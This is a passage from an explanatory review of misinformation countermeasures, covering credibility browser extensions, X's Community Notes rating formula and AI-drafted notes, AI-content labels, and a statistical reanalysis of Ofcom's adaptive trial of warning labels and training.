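Lim and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. Their 18 participants read two Reddit threads, one with the Iffy-Or-Not extension and one without, and wrote notes for future readers about the most dubious passages. With the extension, they looked at more results and made 4.1 searches on average, compared with 2.9 without it. The 4.1 includes clicks on searches that the extension suggested, and ordinary Google searches fell to 1.5. The tool seems to have made checking easier, but participants were no more satisfied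 with their notes.

In interviews, participants said they were more attentive to the comments and more cynical about them. The researchers did not compare reactions to true and false comments, so it is unclear whether participants judged the comments better or just became more distrustful in general. The researchers had also told everyone to read critically, which people don't necessarily do when they browse for fun.

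NudgeCred's field test was smaller still. Twelve people used it on their own Twitter accounts for five days and then gave interviews. Most liked it, and seven said they had noticed the yellow tweets most. One said they had assumed that unmarked tweets were valid, and one user of Iffy-Or-Not worried that people would trust any text without a highlight. Both describe the implied truth effect, though two comments can't show how common it is. Two of the twelve NudgeCred users suggested adding a nudge to the share button.

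An Italian study by Donabauer, Theophilou and colleagues (2024), *Empowering Users and Mitigating Harm*, did test people's judgement, with more encouraging results. Its 120 participants spent at least two minutes on an imitation of X containing eight posts. Of three groups of 40, one saw a plain feed and two saw red or green diagrams beside each post showing whether it contained misinformation or hate speech. One of the groups with diagrams also had a short practice round. Everyone then judged the same eight posts without the diagrams. The average F1 score for spotting misinformation was 0.76 after the plain feed, 0.87 after the diagrams, and 0.89 after the diagrams and practice.

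Donabauer and colleagues suggest that the diagrams worked like training, because the benefit continued after the diagrams were gone. But people may have remembered which posts had been marked red a few minutes earlier. A test with new posts would have shown whether they had learned a skill or only remembered the answers. The diagrams were also always correct, so the results are closer to a best case than to what a real detector would achieve.

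### A larger field trial

The largest field trial of an extension tested NewsGuard, which uses ratings from human experts (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022, *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*). NewsGuard puts a shield beside links in search results and social feeds, green for reliable news sites and red for unreliable ones. In mid-2020, the researchers gave a random group of Americans an incentive to install it. They surveyed 3,337 people before and after, and had browsing records for 968 of them. In the treatment group, 80% passed both checks that the extension was installed and active.

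After about three weeks, the team found no average change in the quality of the news people read, their trust in the media or their belief in false stories about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The trial was large enough to rule out average effects of more than about 0.07 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.09 on reading, so any average effect would be very small.

One reason is that most people had little to improve. More than 65% of those with browsing records had not visited a single unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial. Among the tenth of people with the poorest news diets, the average reliability score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4% during the trial and was up by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version stopped working. Aslett and colleagues say this fits a gradual learning effect. It could also be chance, since they had not planned the analysis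 and it covers only about 97 people.

The pattern resembles Meta's trial of accuracy prompts, where only people who had recently shared misinformation responded. These people are probably also the least likely to install a misinformation detector unless paid. An extension that depends on volunteers could therefore work well for its users and still have little effect on the spread of misinformation.

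None of these studies counted what people shared, although an extension could do so, even for a control group that saw no banners. An extension could also show some people banners on randomly chosen posts, to measure how much the detector adds to the effect of the banners alone. Condom-Tibau and colleagues point to open platforms such as Bluesky as another option, where outside researchers can change the app, the ranking of posts or the moderation service. Researchers have already used a modified app to test measures against emotional manipulation.

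## AI-drafted notes and automatic labels on X

Community Notes shows corrections to everyone on X (formerly Twitter), without requiring an extension. Volunteers write short notes, usually with sources, about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. For readers, the notes act as warning labels with explanations. Twitter started the scheme as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021 and began showing the best-rated notes under posts in the main feed in November 2022.

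Until 2025, people found the posts and wrote the notes, and software only used ratings to work out which notes to show. Since then, AI programs have written a growing share of the notes, often for posts that other software chose. People's ratings still determine which notes appear.

### The rating rule

A note appears when people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the formula at the centre of X's software, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

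*r̂*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms mean:

- *μ* is a baseline rating common to all notes and raters
- *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is
- *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, which the software infers from past ratings and which mostly tracks left and right in politics
- *f*ₙ is the note's slant on the same scale
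- *i*ₙ is the helpfulness that neither generosity nor a shared viewpoint explains

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. X shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to some further conditions.

Suppose that left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −0.8, right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +0.8, and *μ* + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for everyone. If every right-leaning rater finds a note helpful and no left-leaning rater does, the values that fit are *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 0.625. The note fails both tests, even if its supporters outnumber its opponents nine to one. If every rater finds it helpful, *i*ₙ is 0.7 and *f*ₙ is 0, so the note passes.

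This example leaves out a penalty for having few ratings. The software treats each note as if it had also received about nine imaginary ratings that gave it no credit. If *k* is the number of real ratings and *r̄* is the average credit they give the note after the other terms have been subtracted, then

*i*ₙ = *r̄* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

In the example, unanimous praise gives an *r̄* of 0.7, and the note needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40. With five ratings, *r̄* would have to be 1.12, which is impossible for most notes because a rating can't exceed 1.

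The penalty stops a handful of friends from getting a note approved, but it also keeps many good notes below the threshold. Laprevotte counted 529,847 notes that had passed every other main test and were waiting for ratings. About a third of them would have reached the 0.40 threshold with more ratings like those they already had. Most will not get them, and among the notes in this group at least 180 days old, 69% received no ratings from established raters after the third day. A mildly favourable rating can even move a note back below the threshold, because it adds less credit than the extra rating requires.

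Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and added 35,945 others. A broad sample of raters graded the additions about as highly as the notes that only X had published. But the notes that both systems published would have appeared only about an hour earlier, so a better rule would improve coverage more than speed. The replay also can't show how people, including those trying to manipulate the new rule, would behave once they knew it.

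### Late notes and their effect on sharing

Estimates of how much a note reduces sharing vary widely. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites a 2022 study conducted on the platform, in which notes cut reposts by up to 34%. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, cite later studies that found cuts of 46% and 62%. However, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues point out in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) that one research team reported a cut of about 61% in one analysis and no effect on engagement in another.

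The effect of notes is hard to measure because X doesn't assign them at random. Notes go to posts that attract raters, and sharing of any post slows as it ages, so researchers have to estimate how a post would have spread without its note. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 46% figure, also found that notes attached early reduced reposts more, though the researchers warn against reading such comparisons between posts as causal.

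Most notes come late. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined 1,841 misleading posts and found that a note was written a median of 9.7 hours after the post. The note then had to collect ratings. Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours before a note appears, and other research finding that about 80% of a post's engagement happens before then. If 80% of reposts have also happened by then, a note that cuts later reposts by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total.

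Replies are much faster. On the same 1,841 posts, the median time to the first reply that corrected the post with reasoning or evidence was 0.1 hours, or six minutes. A detector could use such replies as an early signal, and the language model that identified them was right 91% of the time. But people also dispute true posts. This was the weakness of NudgeCred's rule, which treated a news tweet as "questionable" if a reply contained a question mark.

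### AI programs as writers

In July 2025 X announced that developers could build programs that write notes, and it admitted the first one on 2 September. These notes go through the same rating process as notes written by people. At the launch, X said the notes would appear "if found helpful by people from different perspectives", according to Social Media Today.

X limits what the programs can submit. According to Miller and colleagues, a new program must first write 50 test notes, nearly all of them with working links and free of abuse. Its daily allowance depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A program with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit 500. X also gives the programs lists of posts to work from, and they can't search the whole platform for false ones. The lists contain posts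 that users have requested a note on or questioned in other ways, such as by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether a post is true.

The most productive program is the Community Writer, which X's own team runs. A filter first estimates whether a post is likely to end up with an approved note, based on features such as its text, its reposts, its author's followers and the author's past notes. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and further models reject weak drafts. These are the results for the largest list of posts over 28 days in June 2026:

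| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Passed the filter | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted for rating | 8,981 |
| Had a note that X showed | 946 |

The filter discards 83% of the posts but keeps about 76% of those on which a person wrote an approved note. The second figure is a kind of recall, but for posts on which raters are likely to approve a note rather than for false posts. The filter is designed to drop false posts that few people will see, because their notes would never collect enough ratings. It may also drop politically divisive claims, where approval from both sides is harder to get.

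Notes that both sides approve seem to be accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% to be entirely accurate. But that study was published in 2024, before AI programs wrote any notes.

### Whether the machine's notes are better

Studies disagree on whether AI-written notes are more likely to appear than notes written by people:

| Study | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
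|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first row comes from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of X's public data by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. The second comes from *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026). Neither comparison controls for the choice of posts. People can write about any post, while AI programs write about posts that users have already questioned, and their allowance rewards them for choosing posts where a note is likely to succeed.

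Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, removed that difference by comparing 1,614 notes submitted by their own program with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The human notes appeared more often, but they had a head start. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written before the program's, because X released a post to AI programs only after enough users had flagged it. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. Under the formula, a note with 22 ratings needs an average credit of 0.56 to appear, while one with 51 needs only 0.47.

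When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 against 0.18. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them equal ratings 71% of the time, and preferred the AI note 16% of the time and the human note 13%. The AI notes are therefore about as good as the human ones, or a little better, and much of the difference in how often they appear comes from timing and the choice of posts.

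Raters thought the AI notes cited better sources and were less argumentative than human notes. But they were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, which they did in 37% of unfavourable or lukewarm ratings of AI notes and 26% of those of human notes. This often happened when the program took a joke or an opinion literally. A note on a joke is equivalent to a false positive, but raters can catch it before the public sees it.

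### The supply of raters

AI programs can write almost unlimited notes, but there are only so many volunteers to rate them. If the programs submitted thousands of weak notes, they would use up ratings that good notes need. According to Miller and colleagues, 54% of the notes awaiting a decision have fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice to appear.

In June 2026 the largest AI program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes that X showed while using 22% of all ratings. That is nearly four times as many successful notes per rating as everyone else produced. One reason is that it checks the ratings on its notes every minute and deletes any note that looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. R Street Institute found a similar advantage for AI programs in general, which needed 304 ratings per successful note compared with 908 for people. These figures don't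 allow for differences between the posts that received notes, and X's team was evaluating its own product.

X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, have done much worse. Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and found that only 1.8% were published, so at most about 3% of the posts received a public note. The median note attracted only 5 raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones, and only 41% of those who rated the first version also rated the second. Revision improved the notes. The shortage of raters seems to be a large part of the problem, although these posts may also have been harder to write about, since 76.5% of them had no other note.

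A different worry is that the programs are replacing the human writers. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that one of them, under the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle, was the most prolific contributor by November 2025, with 1,143 notes since the start of September. At an early stage, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes that appeared each day, according to CJR. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to the news site Indicator, which warned that a few operators now had much of the power that X had promised to users. Keith Coleman, a vice-president of product at X, replied that people clearly value the AI notes.

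Miller and colleagues report that 42% of posts with an approved note had no note from a person. They infer that people saw the AI note and were satisfied, but it is equally possible that someone would have written one if the AI note had not appeared first.

Most of the AI notes seem to have added to the total, although the number of human notes shown has fallen by at least a tenth. This is a rough estimate based on the growth in all notes. X showed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than in September 2025, just before it admitted the first program. If X showed 100 notes a day then, all from people, it now shows 186. If the Community Writer still writes 52% of them, it accounts for about 97, which leaves at most 89 from people. The calculation combines figures from June and September, and people may have written less for other reasons.

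Human raters decide which notes to approve, but only from those already drafted. The largest program uses models from X's own company, so X now heavily influences which claims receive a draft.

### Alerts after the fact

In July 2026, X was developing a feature to notify people who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later received a note (Mehrotra, 2026, *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*). Elon Musk, X's owner, said the alerts would come as private messages (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*). Hutchinson (2026, *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*) observed that this appeared to repeat something X already did. The Saudi news site Akhbaar24 later reported that X had launched the messages.

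This kind of alert is a nudge that comes too late to prevent the original repost. The person can still undo the repost, though, and may be more careful about the next post from the same source. Few of these alerts are mistaken, because X sends them only after raters have approved a note. If most engagement happens before the note appears, the alert is aimed at the people who engaged without seeing the note. X could measure the alert's value by withholding it from a random group and comparing how many people in each group remove their reposts.

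### Automatic detection of AI-generated posts

X is also testing software that detects whether AI made a post. In spring 2026, Social Media Today reported that code in the app suggested X was planning an "AI content detected" alert, which people would apparently see before posting or reposting such material. X had not confirmed the plan. At the time, AI fakes about the war in Iran were spreading on the platform.

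The article compared the alert with a prompt that Twitter introduced in 2020 for people about to retweet an article they had not opened. After seeing the prompt, people opened articles 40% more often and then retweeted them less. The prompt also depended on a detector, but one that only had to check whether the person had clicked the link. The detector was wrong only when someone had read the article elsewhere, and it did not assess whether the article was true. Detecting AI-generated material is much harder, so the new alert would make more mistakes.

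In November 2026 X's head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples of automatic tags that would appear on posts. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the tags would show how AI had been used and why the software had flagged the post. The explanation would make it easier for creators to dispute a tag, and X could use their objections to train the software. O'Herlihy said X relied more on automatic tagging because it was much faster.

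*Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in December that Facebook would stop recommending realistic AI-generated content if its creator had not labelled it. Creators can make the post eligible again by adding the label or asking for a review. The rule penalises a failure to disclose, so it does not stop Facebook from recommending a false post that has the right label.

Detecting AI-generated posts is different from detecting false ones. A true report can have an AI-generated illustration, and a real photograph can have a false caption. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-generated, and that 10 of these and 30 of the other 900 are false. A perfect detector of AI content would flag exactly the 100 AI-generated posts, so as a detector of falsehood it would have 10% precision and 25% recall.

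Community Notes can deal with this distinction because its writers explain what is wrong with a post. But AI programs may be weakest on posts with manipulated or AI-generated media. R Street Institute found that AI programs marked 39% of the posts they wrote about as containing manipulated media, compared with 13% for human writers. Li and Bakker found that the program they tested had little or no advantage over people on posts about AI-generated content. They attributed this to the program's lack of specialised detection tools.

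### What "made by AI" labels do

Randomised experiments suggest that labels about a post's origin affect belief more than sharing, which is discouraging for alerts meant to limit resharing. In two of them, labels saying that AI had generated a post lowered belief in its claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and reduced people's intention to share it by less. The drop in belief would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th, and is roughly a fifth of the gap between people's ratings of true and false news in Pfänder and Altay's pooled studies.

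In another experiment, people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Such labels can therefore lower trust in accurate posts, and when a detector mislabels human writing, the writer can lose credibility. The labels may also lead readers to trust unlabelled images more, as in the implied truth effect.

Another experiment found no significant effect of such labels, so their influence probably depends on the wording and the material. Unlike a bare "made by AI" label, X's planned tags would explain how AI was used. This could help readers tell an AI-edited photograph from an image of an invented event, if they read the explanation and the software describes the editing correctly.

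## Ofcom's trial of labels combined with training

In March 2025 Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, showed 6,000 British adults a simulated social media feed to test warning labels, training, and the two together. The trial isolates the effect of a warning better than the platforms' own tests, which can't separate it from the effect of whatever else the company changed at the same time. The results, published in February 2026 as *Helping Users to Assess Content Online*, are probably the most direct evidence so far on whether labels and training do more together than apart. The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to help people judge the reliability of what they see online, and the regulator plans to use the findings in its advice to platforms.

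### The feed, the quiz and the labels

Each participant saw the same 15 posts in random order, covering politics, health, migration, the economy and science. Ten were true and came from sources such as the Bank of England and the BBC. The other five repeated claims that independent fact-checkers had found false. After each post, people said whether it was true or false and gave their confidence on a scale from 50 (not at all confident) to 100 (completely confident).

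Ofcom combined the two answers into an accuracy score. If *X* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *Z* is the person's confidence, the score for a post is

*Y* = *X* × *Z* + (1 − *X*) × (100 − *Z*)

Someone who is right with a confidence of 80 scores 80, and someone who is wrong with the same confidence scores 20. Someone with no idea scores 50 either way. A participant's result is their average score over all 15 posts.

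The training was a short quiz before the feed. People judged three posts, two of them false, and received instant feedback with tips on spotting false content. Some also saw a reminder of the lessons halfway through the feed.

Three kinds of label could appear, always on the five false posts and never on the true ones:

- an AI label, "AI has flagged this information as fake"
- a fact-checker label, which credited the same verdict to independent fact-checkers
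- a crowdsourced note, which reported that community members thought the information "might be fake" and explained why

Ofcom's trial had 12 arms, combining three levels of training (none, quiz, quiz with reminder) with four levels of labelling (no label or one of the three labels). No one saw the reminder without the quiz, so the trial can show what the reminder adds to the quiz but not what it does by itself.

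### Sending people to the arms that do well

Ofcom used adaptive randomisation, in which later participants are more likely to be assigned to the arms that have done well so far, whereas an ordinary trial would have put 500 people in each arm. It recruited 1,050 people on each of four days and split the first day's group evenly. After each day, it calculated the probability that each of the 12 arms was the best and divided the next day's group according to those probabilities. On the fifth day, it split 1,800 new people equally between the leading arm and the control group, which saw no label and no training.

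The rule for dividing participants among the arms is called exploration sampling. *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021) describes the rule, which gives an arm with probability *p* of being the best a share of the next group proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). After Ofcom's fourth day, the top three arms had probabilities of 50%, 29% and 13%. If there had been another adaptive day, the rule would have given them about 38%, 32% and 17% of the participants. The leader's share is smaller than its probability of being best because checking whether the runner-up is really better requires more data on the runner-up too. Ofcom also guaranteed every arm at least 2% of each day's group, or 21 people.

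The method gives fewer people measures that don't work, and it can screen many measures while still collecting plenty of data on the best ones. In the pre-registration, *Adaptive RCT on Misinformation*, Cibik (2025) reported simulations in which a trial with 4,200 people across 12 arms picked the best arm about 86% of the time. Ofcom's four adaptive days used the same number of people, but the winner had just under a 50% chance of being the best, so the real arms were presumably closer in effectiveness than the simulated ones.

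Adaptive assignment can also distort the results. If an arm happens to draw a few poor performers on the first day, it gets few people afterwards and its average stays too low, whereas an arm with a lucky start gets many more people, who bring its average back towards the true value. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, explain that this can undermine the bell-curve approximation behind ordinary confidence intervals, and that reweighting the data is one way to fix it. Ofcom relied on the 2% minimum to protect its intervals, then re-estimated all the averages with a reweighting method and got nearly the same numbers. Researchers often skip such checks. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, found that only 8 of the 35 health studies where bias in the estimates was relevant had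 measured it.

The highest-scoring of the 12 arms is likely to have been helped a little by chance, so its score will tend to be too high. Testing it again on new people on the fifth day removes that bias.

### What Ofcom found

Average accuracy scores over the first four days were as follows, with the number of people in each arm in brackets:

| | No training | Quiz | Quiz and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
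| No label | 65.62 (141) | 70.00 (228) | 69.00 (205) |
| AI label | 68.70 (136) | 70.70 (632) | 70.50 (828) |
| Fact-checker label | 68.00 (158) | 69.30 (142) | 70.80 (980) |
| Crowdsourced note | 66.50 (149) | 69.60 (172) | 69.80 (387) |

The arm that combined the quiz, the reminder and the fact-checker label scored highest. On the fifth day, it scored 4.86 points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.04 to 5.69), slightly less than its lead of 5.2 points on the earlier days.

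Ofcom reports that training generally beat labels when people saw only one of them. The quiz alone scored 2.0 points more than the fact-checker label alone and 3.5 more than the crowdsourced note, but its 1.3-point lead over the AI label could easily be chance. The crowdsourced note was the only label with hedged wording ("might be"), and Ofcom acknowledges that its poor result may be due more to that wording than to who wrote it.

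Nearly all the improvement came from the false posts. On the fifth day, the best arm scored 88.1 on false posts, against 74.3 for the control group, while their scores on true posts were almost equal (61.5 and 61.1). Because only a third of the posts were false, the 13.8-point gain on them raised the overall score by 4.6 points.

Scores that include confidence hide a small loss of accuracy on the true posts. The best arm's share of correct answers rose from 83.2% to 95.5% on false posts but fell from 67.3% to 65.9% on true ones. That fall has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it isn't quite statistically significant. But in the first four days, all eight arms with the quiz also did worse than the control group on true posts, by 0.1 to 2.7 points. No single difference was significant, and the eight results aren't independent evidence because the arms share one control group. Ofcom's analysis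 of individual posts found that the best arm's scores rose on all five false posts and fell significantly on some of the true ones.

Ofcom found no evidence that the measures tangibly reduced accuracy on genuine information. The trial's mix of posts makes that conclusion look better than it would on a feed with few false posts. In the best arm, participants on average judged about 0.6 more false posts correctly and 0.15 fewer true ones, a net gain. On a feed of 1,000 posts with 10 false ones, the same percentages would mean about 1.2 more correct answers on false posts and 15 fewer on true posts. The gains and losses would be equal if about 11% of posts were false. The fall on true posts may be only chance, in which case this problem would not arise, but a trial with 10 true posts and about 1,760 people on the last day could not establish whether it was.

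Some evidence suggests it is real. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* cites recent studies in which this kind of training made people more inclined to call any statement false. Ofcom's quiz may have encouraged this, because two of its three practice posts were false.

### Whether the measures complement each other

Ofcom says that its results point to "complementarities" between training and labels. In economics, two things are complements when having one makes the other more valuable, which here would mean a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. Ofcom's evidence is that combinations took the top three places, which is a weaker claim. Even the ranking is mixed, since the quiz alone scored higher than three of the six combinations. The quiz with a fact-checker label scored lower than the quiz alone (69.30 against 70.00),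 though the difference is well within the margin of error.

The trial has the four groups that a test of additivity needs. Ofcom did not report one, so the calculations below are this reference's own, using the averages and standard errors that Ofcom published. For the quiz and the AI label:

- the quiz alone gained 70.00 − 65.62 = 4.38 points
- the AI label alone gained 68.70 − 65.62 = 3.08 points
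- the sum of these gains is 7.46 points
- the two together gained 70.70 − 65.62 = 5.08 points

The interaction is therefore 5.08 − 7.46 = −2.38 points. Each of the four averages has its own uncertainty, and these add up as squares. The standard errors are 0.68 for the control group, 0.56 for the quiz, 0.74 for the label and 0.34 for both, so the standard error of the interaction is

√(0.68² + 0.56² + 0.74² + 0.34²) = 1.20

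A 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either way, from −4.7 to almost exactly zero. The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Pair | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain | Interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz + AI label | 7.46 | 5.08 | −2.38 | −4.7 to 0.0 |
| Quiz + fact-checker label | 6.76 | 3.68 | −3.08 | −5.7 to −0.5 |
| Quiz + crowdsourced note | 5.26 | 3.98 | −1.28 | −3.9 to 1.4 |
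| Quiz and reminder + AI label | 6.46 | 4.88 | −1.58 | −3.9 to 0.8 |
| Quiz and reminder + fact-checker label | 5.76 | 5.18 | −0.58 | −2.9 to 1.7 |
| Quiz and reminder + crowdsourced note | 4.26 | 4.18 | −0.08 | −2.6 to 2.4 |

All six interactions are negative, but most of the intervals include zero. They also share a control group, so a chance error in its average score would shift all six in the same direction. Their average is −1.5, with an interval from −3.3 to 0.3. Adding the fifth day's participants greatly enlarges the control group and the winning arm. The average is then about −1.65, with an interval from −3.0 to −0.3. These participants took part on a different day, but the two control groups scored almost the same (65.62 and 65.48). With Ofcom's reweighted averages, the quiz and the AI label look more sub-additive, with an interaction of −3.1.

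The trial found no evidence that training and labels strengthen each other, and some evidence that they overlap. In most cases the combination was at least as good as either part alone, but the gain from adding a label to the quiz was small and uncertain. The AI label added 0.7 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.0.

These intervals are wide largely because of the adaptive design. An arm that did badly from the start would get about 88 people on the first day and 21 on each of the next three, roughly 150 in all. The control group and the three arms with only a label ended up within about 15 people of that number. A test of additivity depends on these groups, but the algorithm assigned few people to them because they were not going to perform best. If Ofcom had split the same 6,000 people evenly between four groups (neither measure, the quiz alone, the AI label alone, and both), the margin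 of error for the interaction would have been about 0.9 points instead of 2.4.

Other researchers have run into this trade-off. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (2025) notes that people often want to estimate things an adaptive trial was not designed to measure, and proposes a method that narrows the resulting intervals by up to half in its tests. Ofcom's trial was partly modelled on one that Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022) reported in *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*. That trial adaptively assigned 4,761 people to 40 combinations of measures. Some combinations had only 89 people, and the team said it lacked the statistical power to compare interactions. In the second stage, 10,531 new people each received only one of the two types of measure.

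Ofcom has not made its data public. With participants' individual answers, an outside researcher could estimate the interaction from all 12 arms and check whether the same people and the same posts accounted for both gains.

### A possible ceiling

The effects of the quiz and the AI label might have been sub-additive because the test was too easy. People in the control group already judged 82.0% of the false posts correctly, compared with 93.5% for those given the quiz and 92.3% for those shown the label. Adding both gains to the control group's figure gives about 104%, so the effects could not have been additive on this measure. The accuracy score leaves a little more room because it includes confidence, but additive gains on false posts would still have required a score of 94 out of 100, with nearly everyone right and almost certain.

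Counting mistakes is one way to allow for the ceiling. The control group got 18.0% of false posts wrong, people given the quiz 6.5% and people shown the AI label 7.7%. If each measure removed the same proportion of mistakes with or without the other, people given both would get about 2.8% wrong (18.0 × 6.5/18.0 × 7.7/18.0). They actually got 5.4% wrong. By this calculation, the quiz and the AI label still made each other less effective or corrected many of the same mistakes.

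The result was different for the winning arm, which combined the quiz and reminder with the fact-checker label. The mistake rate was 6.7% with the quiz and reminder alone and 11.1% with the label alone. If the two worked independently, the expected rate with both would be 4.1%. The actual rate was 4.3%, so they seem to have done so. There is no obvious reason why a reminder would stop the effects of a quiz and a label from overlapping, so chance probably explains much of the difference between the pairs.

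Ofcom suggests that training and labels work in partly different ways, with training encouraging people to assess a post and labels giving them a quick cue from a source they may trust. That may well be true, but the two measures could still correct the same mistakes. The mistakes that remain may come from people who clicked carelessly or who would not have believed any warning.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of a different pair of measures, with 7,286 people. A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, but it made them better at telling true headlines from false ones only when paired with an accuracy prompt. That improvement came from greater belief in true headlines. In Ofcom's trial, everyone had to say after each post whether it was true,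 which amounts to an accuracy prompt repeated 15 times. This may be why the quiz worked well on its own, but that is speculative, because the training differed and Ofcom's gains came on the false posts.

### An AI label with no AI behind it

The trial's largest limitation for hybrid systems is that it didn't include a detector. Ofcom put the words "AI has flagged this information as fake" only on five posts that human fact-checkers had already found false. In effect, participants saw the work of a detector with perfect recall and no false positives, so the trial measured how people respond to a correct verdict credited to AI.

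Participants also didn't take advantage of the fact that every false post had a label. Anyone who noticed this could have called every unlabelled post true and got all 15 right. People with the AI label got 66.8% of true posts right, slightly less than the 68.2% in the control group. This shows no sign of an implied truth effect, which would have raised their scores here.

Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026), in *From TikTok to Telegram*, tested what happens when warnings are sometimes wrong. They showed 1,004 Americans 18 posts, half of them false, with one of several measures or none. In some groups the measure was always right. In others it missed three of the nine false posts and wrongly appeared on two of the nine true ones, a recall of 67% and a precision of 75%. When always right, fact-check notes and lists of suspicious features made people rate false posts as less accurate. With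 the errors, no measure had a significant effect. Some of that loss arose because three of the false posts had no correct warning. The groups were also small, with about 33 people for each measure on each platform. The team deliberately included more errors than recent detectors make, so that people would notice them within 18 posts, and a better detector might keep some of the benefit.

Ofcom's results allow a rough estimate of how an imperfect detector would affect scores. The AI label raised scores on false posts by 9.6 points. Suppose it would lower scores on wrongly flagged true posts by the same amount, which fits the earlier finding that people follow a chatbot's wrong verdicts about as readily as its right ones. With the 83% recall and 14% false positive rate that Aletheia achieved with GPT-4, the label's gain on Ofcom's feed would fall from 3.2 points to about 1.8. On a feed where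 1% of posts are false, the label would lower the average score by about 1.3 points, because it would mislead people about far more posts than it helped them with.

Training might matter most when the detector misses false posts, since it doesn't depend on the detector. If the label appeared on only half of the false posts, people without the quiz would judge about 87% of them correctly, midway between the control group and the label group. People with the quiz would still get about 94%, because the quiz works almost as well on posts without a label. These estimates assume that a missing label doesn't mislead people. For a hybrid system, it matters more whether trained people would also overrule a label wrongly placed on a true post, which Ofcom could have tested by mislabelling a few posts.

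### Judging posts for money, once

Participants received £1.20 for taking part and £0.06 for each correct answer, up to £0.90. People scrolling through a real feed aren't paid for being right. Payment improves people's ability to tell true news from false, so the bonus probably raised the control group's score and left less room for the measures to improve it. Ofcom argues that this is less of a concern because the bonus did not depend on confidence. But the accuracy score still depends heavily on the answers that earned money.

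Ofcom didn't ask whether people would share any of the posts, so its results can't be compared with TikTok's 24%. Measures that improve judgement don't always reduce sharing. In the trial by Offer-Westort and colleagues, warning flags had no effect on whether people in Kenya and Nigeria said they would share false posts about COVID-19 cures, while a nudge to consider accuracy cut such sharing by 4.9%. Hartwig and colleagues found that flawless fact-checks changed accuracy ratings but did not significantly reduce willingness to share. Other experiments have found that labels do reduce sharing, so Ofcom's gains in judgement might partly carry over to sharing.

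Everyone also saw the same five false posts. The confidence intervals reflect how much the results might vary with another 6,000 people, but not with a different set of posts. Five is a small sample, and three of the posts were about politics.

Participants took the quiz minutes before seeing the feed, all in a single session. Ofcom notes that the effect of training may fade. A label appears with the post, so its effect doesn't depend on memory, although people may get used to it. If the quiz's effect fades faster than the label's, adding a label to the quiz would make more difference after a month than it did in the trial. A follow-up with the same people and new posts could measure this.

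## Simulations of several measures at once

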